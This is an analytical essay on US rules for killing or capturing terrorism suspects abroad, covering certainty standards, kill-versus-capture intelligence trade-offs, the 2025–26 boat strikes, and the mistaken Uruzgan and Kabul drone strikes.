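Since 2013, American presidents have set additional standards for killing or capturing terrorism suspects abroad. These are policies, so a president can change or waive them, and all the versions allow exceptions. They include one requirement about whether the person in view is the right one and another about whether anyone else will die. The two are easy to confuse, but a crew may be able to meet either one without the other. For example, it may know exactly who a man is but not who is in the house behind him.

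| Rules | Certainty about the target | Certainty that no civilians will be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 (Obama) | Near certainty that he is the lawful target and is at the place | Near certainty |
| 2017 (Trump) | Standard for his presence censored; reportedly reasonable certainty | Near certainty, though plans for some countries often lowered this to reasonable certainty for adult men |
| 2022 (Biden) | Near certainty that he belongs to an approved terrorist group; standard for matching him to the approved person censored, probably reasonable certainty | Near certainty |
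| Since January 2025 (Trump) | The 2017 standard again | The 2017 standard again |

The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) governed operations outside both the United States and "areas of active hostilities" (recognised battlefields). Agencies had to use all reasonably available resources to establish a target's identity, which placed heavy demands on surveillance aircraft over Yemen and Somalia. They also had to find that capture was not feasible, though lawyers dispute whether international law requires this. Agencies could strike targets other than listed individuals without knowing a name, but they had to have near certainty that a lawful terrorist target was present and explain why they needed authority for such strikes.

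The protection for bystanders in this guidance also depended on how officials classified them. It covered "non-combatants", a term that excluded anyone the United States could lawfully attack. If analysts wrongly counted a neighbour as a fighter, they would not see his death as a breach of the requirement.

An earlier procedure relied on counting sources. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* cites a leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. According to the study, two independent forms of intelligence had to indicate that the person belonged to an approved terrorist organisation, and no intelligence could contradict this. Seven decision-makers had to approve, and one objection stopped the operation. Staff can check a rule like this more easily than "near certainty", provided the two sources are independent.

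The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) replaced the Obama guidance and covered counterterrorism operations anywhere abroad. The published copy still requires near certainty that no non-combatants will be hurt, but censors removed the passage on how certain an attacker must be that the target is present. Human Rights Watch (2017), drawing on press reports, wrote that this standard had been lowered to "reasonable certainty". According to the ACLU's *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill*, the change is in the censored passage.

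The exceptions mattered at least as much as the text of the rules. In 2021 Gulf News reported that a Biden administration review had found plans for certain countries that required near certainty that women and children would not be harmed, but only reasonable certainty for adult men. That distinction fits badly with Article 50, which treats a person as a civilian in case of doubt, regardless of age or sex. Thomas Bossert, a former Trump adviser who helped produce the 2017 rules, defended them and wanted officials to examine their results before replacing them. Officials were waiting to learn where they could base aircraft after leaving Afghanistan, because that would determine how long a drone could watch a site before a strike.

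The replacement, the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* of October 2022, split identification into two parts. Agencies needed near certainty that the approved individual was a member of a terrorist group. They also had to establish that the person they were about to attack was that individual, but censors removed the level of confidence required. The New York Times inferred from the length of the gap that the missing words were probably "reasonable certainty". If so, the rules required less certainty for the second judgment, even though a mistake there could kill someone who was never approved as a target.

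Just Security notes that even "near certainty" has no settled meaning in practice, and that a strike in Somalia under that standard reportedly caused an unexpected casualty. Near certainty allows for occasional errors, so one unexpected casualty doesn't prove that officials misapplied the standard. Judging whether they did would require counting errors across many strikes.

On 30 January 2025, President Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum and brought back the 2017 rules. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms that those rules have been the policy for direct action since then. Officials told CBS News that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also signed a directive giving commanders more freedom to choose targets. One senior defence official thought this could weaken terrorist groups faster but would raise the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

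The administration has also dissolved a civilian protection mission of around 200 people, Allam reports in *The US built a blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties*, a ProPublica article written after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. In August 2026 the Pentagon told Congress that it had a strong record of complying with the law of war. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) disputes this.

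### Ninety percent sure, with five minutes left

Suppose the bomb-maker is a lawful target, and analysts think there is a 90 percent chance that the man in the yard is him. The man will leave in five minutes, and a second drone with a better camera is ten minutes away.

The crew can't get the second drone's pictures before he leaves, but they can use the five minutes to call an analyst who has seen him before or ask what the informant said he was wearing. If the first drone can follow the car, they may be able to keep checking after he drives away. A credible report that he will plant a bomb within the hour would weaken the case for following him, while a report that he might build one next month would strengthen it.

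If the crew have made every feasible check and still have a 10 percent doubt that the man is the bomb-maker, a literal reading of Article 50 rules out a strike. Under the British declaration, the answer depends on whether one chance in ten of killing a civilian is "substantial", and it is hard to see why it wouldn't be if there is time to reduce it. A strike is probably easier to justify under the revised American manual, because the available information indicates that he is the bomb-maker.

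Ninety percent confidence falls short of any ordinary meaning of near certainty, so the 2013 policy rules would forbid the strike unless someone approved an exception. The identification might pass as reasonable certainty under the 2017 rules, which now apply again, and perhaps under the 2022 rules if their missing words are what they seem to be. But two people went into the house and only one came out. If a missile could hurt the person still inside, and that person may be a civilian, the strike fails the separate requirement of near certainty that no civilian will be harmed. Waiting might reduce that risk, because the man may soon be alone on an empty road, but he may also reach the market.

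Some invented figures show what the crew would gain and lose by following him. Say they keep sight of the car 70 percent of the time, the second drone's identification is right nine times in ten, and its errors are independent of the earlier ones. The commander strikes only if the second drone confirms the identification. Leaving other people aside, 100 such cases would turn out like this on average:

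| Choice | Wrong man killed | Bomb-maker escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Strike at once | 10 | 0 |
| Follow, and strike only if the second drone agrees | 0.7 | 33.3 |

The confirmation raises the probability that the man is the bomb-maker from 90 to about 99 percent. Following him saves about nine wrongly identified men and lets 33 bomb-makers escape. Judged by expected harm alone, following him is better only if one escape is less than about 28 percent as bad as killing one wrong man. Neither the Protocol nor the American policies specify that ratio. A commander who must be nearly certain has to wait whatever the ratio is, and so accepts the escapes.

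### When the 90 percent comes from software

Recognition software often attaches a confidence score to each result. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the software is right, so about 90 percent of results scored at 90 percent are correct. If only 60 percent of those results are correct, the software is overconfident, and a commander who reads the score as a probability will kill the wrong person four times as often as expected.

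Testers can check calibration by comparing scores with known answers, but the result may not hold in another place. Suppose a system flags 90 percent of fighters and 10 percent of everyone else. In a test with 100 fighters and 100 civilians, it flags 90 fighters and 10 civilians, so a flag is right 90 percent of the time. In a town with 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, it flags 90 fighters and 990 civilians, so a flag is right only about 8 percent of the time, even though the system's error rates have not changed. If it still displays "90 percent", it greatly overstates the chance that a flagged person is a fighter.

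A system's overall accuracy can also be much higher than its accuracy in particular conditions. If 780 of 800 identifications in daylight are correct but only 120 of 200 at dusk, the system is right 90 percent of the time overall. A crew watching a yard at dusk should rely on the 60 percent figure for those conditions. A force that rarely learns whom its strikes killed may lack the information it needs to check its system's scores.

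Even a well-calibrated score may measure something other than whether a person is a lawful target. A 90 percent match between two faces is evidence of a man's identity, and a 90 percent match with the movements of known suspects is evidence that he behaves like them. Neither means there is a 90 percent chance that he is a lawful target, or shows who is in the house. A score alone therefore meets none of these standards. It can help verify a target if its users know what it measures and how often it has been right in similar conditions, but they still have to make the other feasible checks.

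An autonomous weapon may attack without anyone seeing the score first. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, so people who have chosen only a category of target can't fully meet that duty when they activate the weapon. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that they must finish verifying before launch. On either view, if the weapon attacks whenever a score passes a cutoff, developers or commanders must choose that cutoff in advance, and neither the treaty nor the manual gives a number.

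## Killing, capturing or continuing to watch a suspect

Suppose the crew know for certain that the man in the yard is the bomb-maker and that nobody else is near him. A strike would satisfy every standard of certainty but could still be a bad choice, because killing him would lose what he knows about who pays him and where the finished bombs are. Atkinson and colleagues' basic model does not account for this loss.

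While the crew watch a suspect, they can see whom he meets and which houses he uses, and his calls can still be intercepted, but they can't see what is in his notebook. If soldiers capture him, they can read it and question him, but they can no longer follow him to his contacts. A strike usually ends the surveillance and also loses the chance to question him or read the notebook. Analysts can still learn indirectly by listening to what people say about his death and seeing who takes over his work.

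How much intelligence a strike destroys depends on the suspect. A courier may know only two names and be most useful if left free, because he will lead the crew watching him to people he couldn't have identified in an interrogation. An organiser probably knows far more than a camera can record, so capturing him yields more intelligence than continuing to watch him.

In 2006 an American task force hunting Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, used all three methods in turn. Interrogators learned about his spiritual adviser from prisoners. The task force had drone crews follow the adviser instead of seizing him, and on 7 June he led them to a house near Baquba. Commanders feared that Zarqawi would get away before soldiers arrived, so aircraft bombed the house, killing both men and several other people. If the task force had killed the adviser when it first found him, it would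 have lost this way of finding Zarqawi.

### How one raid supplied the next

That task force went from fewer than twenty raids a month in 2004 to about 300 two years later. This was possible because each raid supplied targets for others. A captured phone contains numbers, papers contain addresses, and a prisoner may explain who a nickname refers to. Each source can also be checked against the others, for example when a prisoner denies knowing a man whose number is in his phone.

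Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Say a raid yields four new leads on average, and a strike yields half a lead, from what analysts overhear afterwards. One lead in five results in another operation. A raid then produces 0.8 further operations and a strike 0.1. If r is the average number of further operations that each operation produces, and r is below 1, ten starting targets lead to 10/(1 − r) operations in all:

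| Mix of operations | r | Operations from ten starting targets |
|---|---|---|
| All strikes | 0.10 | 11 |
| Three-quarters strikes, one-quarter raids | 0.275 | 14 |
| Half and half | 0.45 | 18 |
| All raids | 0.80 | 50 |

Most of the benefit appears only when nearly all the operations are raids, because each raid's leads are then followed up with another raid. The benefit also depends on the raids succeeding. If half of them find nothing, r falls to 0.4 and ten targets lead to only 17 operations.

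The formula counts operations, whether or not they reach the right people. A wrong name in a notebook can lead soldiers to a house as easily as a correct one, and the phones of the family living there also contain names that could lead to more operations. Keith Dear objects that the method keeps running even when it under-delivers. His objection applies more to the bottom row of the table than to the top one.

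### The 2013 Pentagon study of Yemen and Somalia

The best public evidence of what happens when captured material runs short is a secret Pentagon study leaked to The Intercept, an American investigative news site. The Intercept's *Small Footprint Operations 2/13* (2015) reproduces slides from February 2013, and its *Small Footprint Operations 5/13* (2015) reproduces a summary from that May. A Pentagon task force on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance produced the study, with analysis by IBM. Between July and October 2012, the study team interviewed members of the special operations force responsible for the region. It also collected data on that force's operations from January 2011 to June 2012, though some charts extend a few months beyond that.

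About 75 percent of the completed operations were strikes, so analysts received very little captured material or information from interrogations and had to build their target files from other sources. Intercepted signals, often from foreign partners, made up 57 percent of the references in those files, and informants' reports, mostly from the CIA, made up nearly all the rest. In the Iraqi files from 2007, captured material and interrogations supplied most of the phone numbers, locations and names, and forces often acted on them within days.

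The two settings also differed in other ways. The figures below come from the slides and from *Firing Blind*, The Intercept's article about them.

| | Iraq or Afghanistan | Yemen and Somalia |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to act on a target | Days to weeks | Months to years |
| Distance from base to target | 80 percent within 150 km (Iraq) | About 450–500 km (Yemen), over 1,000 km (Somalia) |
| Mobile-phone intelligence reports per month | 8,900 (Afghanistan) | 50 (Yemen), 160 (Somalia) |

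The rules were stricter too. The president had to approve each target, and building the case usually took several months of intelligence work. The force then had to identify the person with near certainty, which required more surveillance and left fewer opportunities to strike. Intercepted signals led to about two-thirds of the initial finds. Video became more important afterwards, when crews had to keep a man in view while analysts checked his build or his walk.

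Operations that failed early usually did so because analysts couldn't confirm the person's identity. Later failures occurred because analysts lost that certainty or because the target was somewhere a strike might harm civilians. The study treats both as performance problems. But if a crew held fire because the man had entered a crowded building, the rule had worked as intended, and more or better cameras would not necessarily have changed the outcome.

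According to the February slides, the lack of captured material was "probably the most significant reason for the low rate of finishes". The May summary drops "probably" and applies the claim to delays. Neither includes an analysis that separates this cause from the others. Iraq in 2007 had well over 100,000 American troops, short flights and looser rules, so the faster pace there can't be due only to prisoners and notebooks. The counts of strikes and sources are better evidence than the ranking of causes.

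The study also came from an organisation concerned with surveillance equipment, which had a stake in the conclusions. The Intercept reports that the military was then eager to make the case for more bases, more drones and better sensors. The study recommends longer-range aircraft, sharper video and more interception of phones. Yet the May summary links gaps in continuous coverage to only about 10 percent of the failures to find or fix a target. The conclusion that captures matter is more believable, because it also supports measures other than new sensors. General Joseph Votel, who then led US Special Operations Command, agreed in 2015 that his forces got much more from capturing people or material than from killing.

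The study contains little about people killed by mistake in strikes. Interrogations and captured papers can expose a false identification, so a campaign made up mostly of strikes loses a way to find its errors as well as a source of new targets.

### The case for striking promptly

Commanders can seize a suspect's notebooks only if their forces can reach him. In much of Yemen and Somalia, no American soldiers were nearby, and the local forces that might have arrested suspects were unreliable. The Intercept notes that researchers had linked those forces to the torture of prisoners. Partners can also use an ally's weapons for their own ends. In 2011, US officials told the Wall Street Journal that the US had killed a local governor in Yemen because Yemeni officials had not mentioned that he was at a gathering of al-Qaeda figures. The Yemeni government disputed this account.

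Raids can be deadlier than strikes, so a comparison of strikes with captures has to include the captures that go wrong. In Mogadishu in October 1993, American troops captured the men they had come for, but 18 American soldiers and hundreds of Somalis died in the battle that followed. In January 2017, US Navy commandos raided the Yemeni village of Yakla, largely to collect intelligence. One commando was killed, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 25 dead civilians, nine of them children under 13. A missile strike on an empty stretch of road might have killed only its target.

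Waiting can leave a dangerous suspect free for years, sometimes with terrible results. In December 1998 American officials had intelligence that Osama bin Laden was staying in Kandahar. According to the 9/11 Commission, they decided against firing cruise missiles because they doubted he would still be there and feared killing many bystanders. Nobody knew then that he would go on to organize the September 11 attacks, and the strike might have missed him.

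Continuing to watch a suspect also has a drawback, because it uses scarce aircraft. According to The Intercept's documents, average coverage over Yemen was 2.9 "orbits", each meaning one aircraft overhead around the clock. Watching one man continuously therefore took about a third of the available coverage. When a strike was near, commanders also moved aircraft away from other suspects, and analysts might have to start looking for those people again.

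A prisoner may say nothing, lie, or know only things that stop being useful within a week. If a suspect is one of the few people who can build a certain kind of bomb, killing him prevents attacks even if useful intelligence is lost. The argument for striking at once is strongest when the suspect is about to attack, soldiers who could capture him are hours away, and nobody else is near him.

But capture is sometimes impossible only because of earlier decisions. The study follows one target, code-named Peckham. A strike on him missed in June 2011 because of an aircraft malfunction and problems with approval and command. Crews found him again in January 2012 and let one opportunity pass, and a strike killed him nine days later. By then arresting him in Somalia was probably unrealistic. But according to the same timeline, he had been in the United Kingdom for part of 2006 to 2009, sending money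 to al-Qaeda's allies, and police there could have arrested him if they had enough evidence. Governments also affect whether a later commander can capture anyone when they decide where to keep troops, which local forces to train and whether they are willing to hold prisoners.

### What studies of strikes on leaders have found

A strike might be worth the lost intelligence if it crippled the target's organisation. Researchers have mostly studied whether losing a leader has this effect, and their results conflict.

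Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) examined 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which a state killed or captured a group's leader. Jordan counted a case as a success if the group was inactive for the next two years. Of the groups that had lost leaders, 53 percent declined, compared with 70 percent of those that had not. Old, large and religious groups were especially durable. However, governments tend to hunt the leaders of the most dangerous groups, which may be the ones that would have survived anyway.

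Bryan Price reached a more favourable conclusion in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), which measured how long 207 terrorist groups lasted between 1970 and 2008. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that kept its leader. The effect had halved by the tenth year and disappeared at around twenty years. Both killing and capturing leaders shortened groups' lives. Most of the groups that worry governments have existed for decades, so Price's findings offer less support for strikes on them than the eightfold figure suggests.

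In *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), Patrick Johnston tried to address selection bias by comparing successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with failed ones. Whether an attempt succeeds is partly luck, so the insurgent groups in the two sets should be fairly similar. Across 118 attempts in 90 counterinsurgency campaigns, governments were roughly 30 percentage points more likely to win after a successful attempt, and insurgent attacks fell.

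Anouk Rigterink made a similar comparison for American drone strikes in Pakistan in *The Wane of Command* (2021) and found the opposite effect on attacks. In three of the six months after a strike killed its leader, a group carried out 48 to 70 percent more attacks than it would have after a miss. Rigterink argues that attacks rose because new leaders struggle to control their followers. Both findings could be right, because a group may become more violent for half a year and still lose the war. Johnston's cases also include campaigns in which large ground forces could exploit the confusion after a leader's death.

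Bryce Loidolt's *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022) uses al-Qaeda's own letters and reports to assess the effect of drone strikes in Pakistan. The early strikes, which were few and aimed at senior leaders, did limited damage. After the pace increased in 2008, al-Qaeda lost experienced people faster than it could replace them, cut back its communications and tried to leave the area. The documents are strong evidence because members had little reason to exaggerate their losses to one another. Soldiers collected them from Osama bin Laden's house in Abbottabad, and an air strike would probably have buried or burned many of them, which counts against relying on strikes alone. The strikes also led al-Qaeda's members to use their phones less, which disrupted the group but left analysts with fewer calls to intercept.

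*War-Fighting or Enhanced Policing* (Lehrke and Schomaker, 2015) compares killing and capturing more directly, using annual data from 2001 to 2011. In one model, each additional drone or air strike in Pakistan and Yemen was associated with about 22 more terrorist attacks worldwide that year, and each additional rendition with about 43 fewer. Rendition here means seizing a suspect and transferring him to secret or foreign custody without a court's approval, and many of those prisoners were tortured. Renditions were also associated with fewer deaths from terrorism, while strikes had no clear relationship with deaths. Ordinary arrests were associated with slightly more attacks.

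These figures are too weak to guide a decision. The study covers only eleven years, and some of its models use up to six explanatory variables. Drone strikes became common late in the period and renditions were concentrated in its early years, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan pushed up the worldwide number of attacks. Almost anything that grew over the decade would look harmful in such data. More attacks could also lead to more strikes, instead of the other way round. Lehrke and Schomaker acknowledge the small dataset and say they are confident only about the direction and rough size of the effects, but even that seems too optimistic.

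The studies' findings differ partly because they measure different outcomes. A group's survival, a government's victory, attacks over the next six months and the quality of an organisation's staff do not always change together. The studies also use different comparisons, none of which closely matches the commander's choice. Comparing hits with misses doesn't show what would have happened if the drone had kept watching, because a group whose leader survives a missile knows that someone is hunting him.

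None of the studies measures how much intelligence was lost with each death or gained from each prisoner. Price compares killings with captures, but only by how long the group lasted. To measure the information, a researcher would need to trace later operations back to the raid or strike that produced their leads, and check whether those operations reached the right people. Armed forces may have such records, but they are secret. Until someone can study them, the argument that killing suspects loses a lot of intelligence rests on the fact that the dead can't be questioned, the Pentagon's comparison and the testimony of commanders.

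### Whether the law requires capture

Lawyers agree that the law of war forbids attacking an enemy who has surrendered or is helpless from wounds, but they disagree about whether soldiers may kill a lawful target who is in neither position when they could capture him instead.

Israel's Supreme Court ruled in December 2006 on the killing of suspected militants in the occupied Palestinian territories. It refused to ban the practice outright, but it ruled that the army may not attack a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities if it can use less harmful means, and that it should prefer to arrest, question and try him. Soldiers don't have to attempt an arrest if it would endanger their lives too much or harm bystanders more than an attack would. The court noted that arrest might be especially practical under occupation, where an army controls the territory. It based the rule on proportionality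 in Israeli law, so the ruling doesn't settle what international law requires elsewhere.

The Red Cross took a broader position in its non-binding 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities. It said force against a lawful target must not exceed what is actually necessary to achieve a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. Under this rule, killing someone who poses no immediate danger and whom soldiers could easily arrest would be unlawful. Troops would not have to take additional risks, and the Red Cross expected the rule to matter mainly where a force already controls the area.

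W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer who had taken part in the expert meetings behind the guidance, rejected this part of it in 2010. He argued that no treaty contains such a duty, that states don't behave as if one existed, and that soldiers in combat can't be expected to escalate force step by step as police officers do. In 2013 Ryan Goodman, a law professor, defended a narrower duty. He argued from the treaties' negotiating history that they forbid killing an enemy when capture would clearly be enough and could be done without any disadvantage to the attacker. Michael Schmitt replied that the law protects people who are already defenceless but doesn't otherwise require soldiers to try capture first.

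Parks is probably right that few governments accept a general duty to capture. The disagreement also affects fewer cases than the heated debate suggests, since even supporters of the duty excuse soldiers from dangerous arrests. Neither side would demand a raid on the man in the yard, since no troops are near. If he drove up to a checkpoint where twenty friendly soldiers could surround him, the Red Cross rule would require them to arrest him, while on Parks's view they could lawfully shoot him. They would probably still want him alive for military reasons, because of what he knows.

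The law is much clearer outside armed conflict. Human rights law applies the rules of policing there, so officers may kill only when they can't otherwise protect life. The first legal question about a strike may therefore be whether it is part of an armed conflict.

### US strikes on boats alleged to carry drugs

That question became urgent on 2 September 2025, when the US military began destroying boats that it said were smuggling drugs in the Caribbean, and later in the eastern Pacific. The Associated Press' *US military kills 2 in strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026) reports that the strikes had killed at least 248 people by 6 December 2026. Scripps News' *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* cites a slightly higher count by CNN, even though that count ends on 30 November, and puts the number of vessels at 81 or more. President Trump says the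 country is in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels. Democratic lawmakers and military legal scholars call the strikes extrajudicial killings. The military has not published evidence that the boats carried drugs.

American forces already had a way to stop such boats. The Coast Guard orders them to halt, fires warning shots if necessary, and then shoots out the engines. In *Killing Spree*, a study for the human rights group WOLA, Isacson and Walsh (2026) point out that the Coast Guard keeps the cargo as evidence and arrests the crew, who may become useful intelligence sources. The study quotes two former officers who say the Coast Guard has stopped more than 1,000 vessels this way without deliberately killing anyone. If police rules apply, that record makes it very hard to argue that killing the crews is unavoidable.

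Strikes have not completely replaced arrests. The Lead Inspector General's report to Congress, *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), counts at least 19 vessels struck and an estimated 56 people killed or presumed dead between April and June 2026. In the same three months, the Coast Guard made 25 interceptions, seized nearly 21 tons of cocaine and detained 45 people. The Coast Guard says it has not changed its operations, but it kept about two cutters a day in the area, down from five in August and September 2025. Its drug seizures in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year were 36 percent lower than a year earlier, possibly because fewer boats sailed, fewer cutters were there to stop them, or aircraft had already sunk some of the cargo.

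General Francis Donovan, who heads US Southern Command, told Congress that the military selects boats based on what they are doing and whether the people aboard belong to designated groups. His command would not publicly explain how it chooses between a strike and an interception. The Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether strikes in the region followed the six-phase targeting cycle.

The government argues that arrests had failed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the day after the first strike that cartels expect to lose two percent of their cargo and treat it as a cost of business, so only blowing up the boats will stop them. There was a real shortage of ships and aircraft. In 2025 the previous head of Southern Command said that because of it he could intercept only about 10 to 20 percent of the traffic his command detected. Strikes can reach boats that no cutter is near enough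 to stop, and they don't put boarding parties in danger.

Officials also say that the campaign works, and claimed at a briefing for its first anniversary that illicit maritime activity had fallen by 65 percent in the western Caribbean and 60 percent in the eastern Caribbean, according to a magazine report quoted in Hill's (2026) *Officials provide update on Operation Southern Spear 1 year after its launch*. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s strikes against narco-terrorist boats to continue through end of term* reports that officials expect the campaign to last as long as the Trump presidency.

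But less boat traffic does not necessarily mean fewer drugs. Experts cited by the Lead Inspector General say that traffickers have moved cocaine to land routes and container ships. Just Security's *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful*, by a group of retired senior Coast Guard officers, finds that the price, purity and availability of cocaine in the United States have largely returned to their earlier levels. Donovan himself told a Senate committee in March 2026 that "the boat strikes aren't the answer" (quoted in The Maritime Executive's *One Survivor of Latest U.S. Strike on Suspected Drug Smuggling Boat*, 2026). The number of vessels struck then rose from 12 in the first quarter of the year to 19 in the second.

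The retired officers' main complaint about intelligence is that investigators can't question dead suspects or search sunken boats. They think the strikes kill replaceable crew members and leave the people who finance and direct them untouched. They also say that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands have responded to the strikes by restricting the intelligence they share with the United States, or how it may use that intelligence. A single strike in Yemen would be less likely to cause such a loss. Nobody has published an estimate of how much intelligence the United States has lost in these ways. The officers are not neutral, because they spent their careers on the system that the strikes threaten, but their point about evidence is hard to dispute.

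Searching a boat also shows whether the suspicion was right. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* reports that 21 percent of the vessels the Coast Guard stopped off Venezuela between September 2024 and early October 2025 carried no drugs. The military may use stricter criteria for strikes than the Coast Guard does for boarding, so this figure is not an estimate of how many strikes hit innocent crews. But a boarding party that finds no drugs can let the boat go, while a mistaken strike may never be discovered. Turse (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* that one official admitted a strike may have killed victims of human trafficking.

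Events off Ecuador come closest to a test of capturing suspects instead of killing them. An agreement with the Ecuadorian government barred American forces from blowing up boats with people still aboard, so between 28 August and 16 September 2026 they seized nearly 200 men from eight fishing boats, which they accused of refuelling smugglers, and then bombed the empty boats. According to *'Utterly innocent'* (Prager, 2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times, US forces interrogated the men, beat and tortured some of them, and handed most of them to Ecuador for prosecution. All of them have since gone free for lack of evidence. Their release doesn't prove that every man was innocent, since any evidence aboard sank with the boats. But without the agreement, the same intelligence might have led to nearly 200 deaths.

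## When longer surveillance fails to prevent mistaken strikes

If nobody can capture the man in the yard and the crew aren't sure who he is, the commander will usually want to keep watching. The case for doing so has three steps:

1. The longer a crew watches, the more evidence it collects.
2. The more evidence it has, the better it can tell a bomb-maker from anyone else.
3. Better identification means fewer mistaken strikes, so waiting protects civilians.

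In two of the best-documented mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan, crews watched their targets for hours and then killed only civilians. The surveillance mostly made them more confident in an error they had made near the start.

### The Uruzgan convoy, February 2010

Early on 21 February 2010, US Special Forces and Afghan troops landed in Uruzgan province to search a village after daybreak. They had intelligence that enemy fighters were about to attack them. Aircraft then spotted two vehicles driving towards them in the dark. For about three and a half hours, a Predator drone operated by a crew in Nevada followed these vehicles and a third that joined them. Analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed messages to the crew but had no direct link to the soldiers, who heard only what the crew told them by radio.

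*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, part of geographer Derek Gregory's reconstruction on Geographical Imaginations, quotes the crew's conversation. It draws on the military's investigation file, which is listed in the ACLU's *Targeted Killing FOIA Database*. At 5:34 the pilot and the camera operator thought they saw a man with a rifle and began calling the passengers "military-age males". Two minutes later the analysts reported a child beside one of the vehicles, and then two children. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. "Why didn't he say possible child?" the pilot complained, and asked why the analysts were so quick to report children but not rifles.

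The pilot passed the report on, but as "two possible children", in a message that also mentioned a possible rifle. The transcript suggests that the soldiers heard this weaker version, though some later accounts say they never knew the analysts had reported children. Three minutes after that message, the pilot told them that the men might be using human shields. He may have been describing what the analysts reported as a man helping a child into a car.

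The error grew as people repeated it. At 5:36 headquarters logged a positive identification of 43 to 55 people carrying weapons, while the analysts were reporting one possible rifle. Nobody added to the log for the next two hours. The ground commander asked for helicopters as a precaution, but staff at the helicopter base understood that troops were already fighting. The crews took off believing that 35 to 50 Taliban were closing in.

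When the helicopters attacked, the convoy had turned away and was about 12 km from the soldiers. The crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women were present. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) puts the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The journalist David Cloud later reported an American count of 15 or 16 dead, while village elders counted 23, including boys aged three and four.

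Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, credited the ground commander with "tactical patience" for letting the situation develop. He found that the drone crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, and that command posts had failed to analyse what was happening. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO force, punished six officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

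Longer surveillance did not always produce more evidence. A military spokesman quoted in Salon's *American drones at fault in killing of Afghan innocents* (2010) said that the crew could see only the people in the back of the pickup, because the others were in closed cars. Another hour of watching closed cars would have added little. But one of the women later said that men and women had all got out to pray at dawn, so the women may have been visible to the camera for a few minutes.

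### The Kabul strike, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Three days later, the Americans running strikes over the city were watching a house they linked to ISIS-K, the local branch of Islamic State. In the previous 36 hours they had received more than 60 reports of imminent attacks, some of which contradicted each other. A white Toyota Corolla, an extremely common car in Afghanistan, came up repeatedly.

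General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, described what followed in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped at the house, and its occupants took a bag from a man there. As many as six drones had been watching the house, and the Americans then followed the car for eight hours. Its driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. He drove to its office, ran errands, loaded containers into the boot, dropped off his passengers and went home. At around 11:20, just as men were unloading bags at the aid office, the Americans received intelligence that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies.

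Ahmadi backed the car into his family's yard, about three kilometres from the airport, at 4:51. The commander of the strike cell, the team running the operation, ordered the attack while the car was stationary, partly to reduce the risk to bystanders. Two minutes later a missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, lists the nine as his son Zamir, 20, his cousin Naser, 30, and seven children aged between two and sixteen.

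McKenzie said that this "was not a rushed strike", but also that there had been no time to develop a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because eight hours of video showed only what the driver did that day. A record of the previous week might have shown him making the same trip to the same office.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people for a second investigation and found no violation of the law. The Department of the Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributes the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication failures. Said told reporters, in remarks published by Air & Space Forces Magazine, that he thought the intelligence was probably sound but was mistakenly connected to that particular house and car. He also said, according to The Intercept (2021), that if there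 was a Corolla worth following, the Americans never followed it.

McKenzie had been sure about the house because militants fired rockets from it the next day. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* cites later New York Times reporting that the military still did not know where the ISIS-K building was.

The team also misjudged who was in the yard, reporting two adult men. Said found signs of a child in the video from two minutes before the launch, though he called them "100 percent not obvious". He later told The New York Times that two children were visible nine seconds before the launch. CIA analysts reportedly noticed children too, but their warning did not reach the operators in time. Waiting for the car to stop was a sensible way to protect passers-by on the road, but it moved the strike to a yard where children were running out to meet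 their father.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits a belief, and to read unclear evidence as if it fitted. The people watching in both cases did this repeatedly:

| What they saw | How they read it | The likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan: no visible weapons under loose clothing | The men were hiding their weapons | Most or all of them had none |
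| Uruzgan: people stopping to pray at dawn | Taliban behaviour | The ordinary Muslim dawn prayer |
| Kabul: a man handing over a computer bag | A bomb, since the airport bomber had used such a bag | A laptop bag |
| Kabul: men loading heavy containers | Explosives | Water for a house with an unreliable supply |
| Kabul: a man walking up to the parked car | An accomplice | The driver's cousin |
| Kabul: a large fireball after the missile hit | Explosives in the car | Probably a propane tank |

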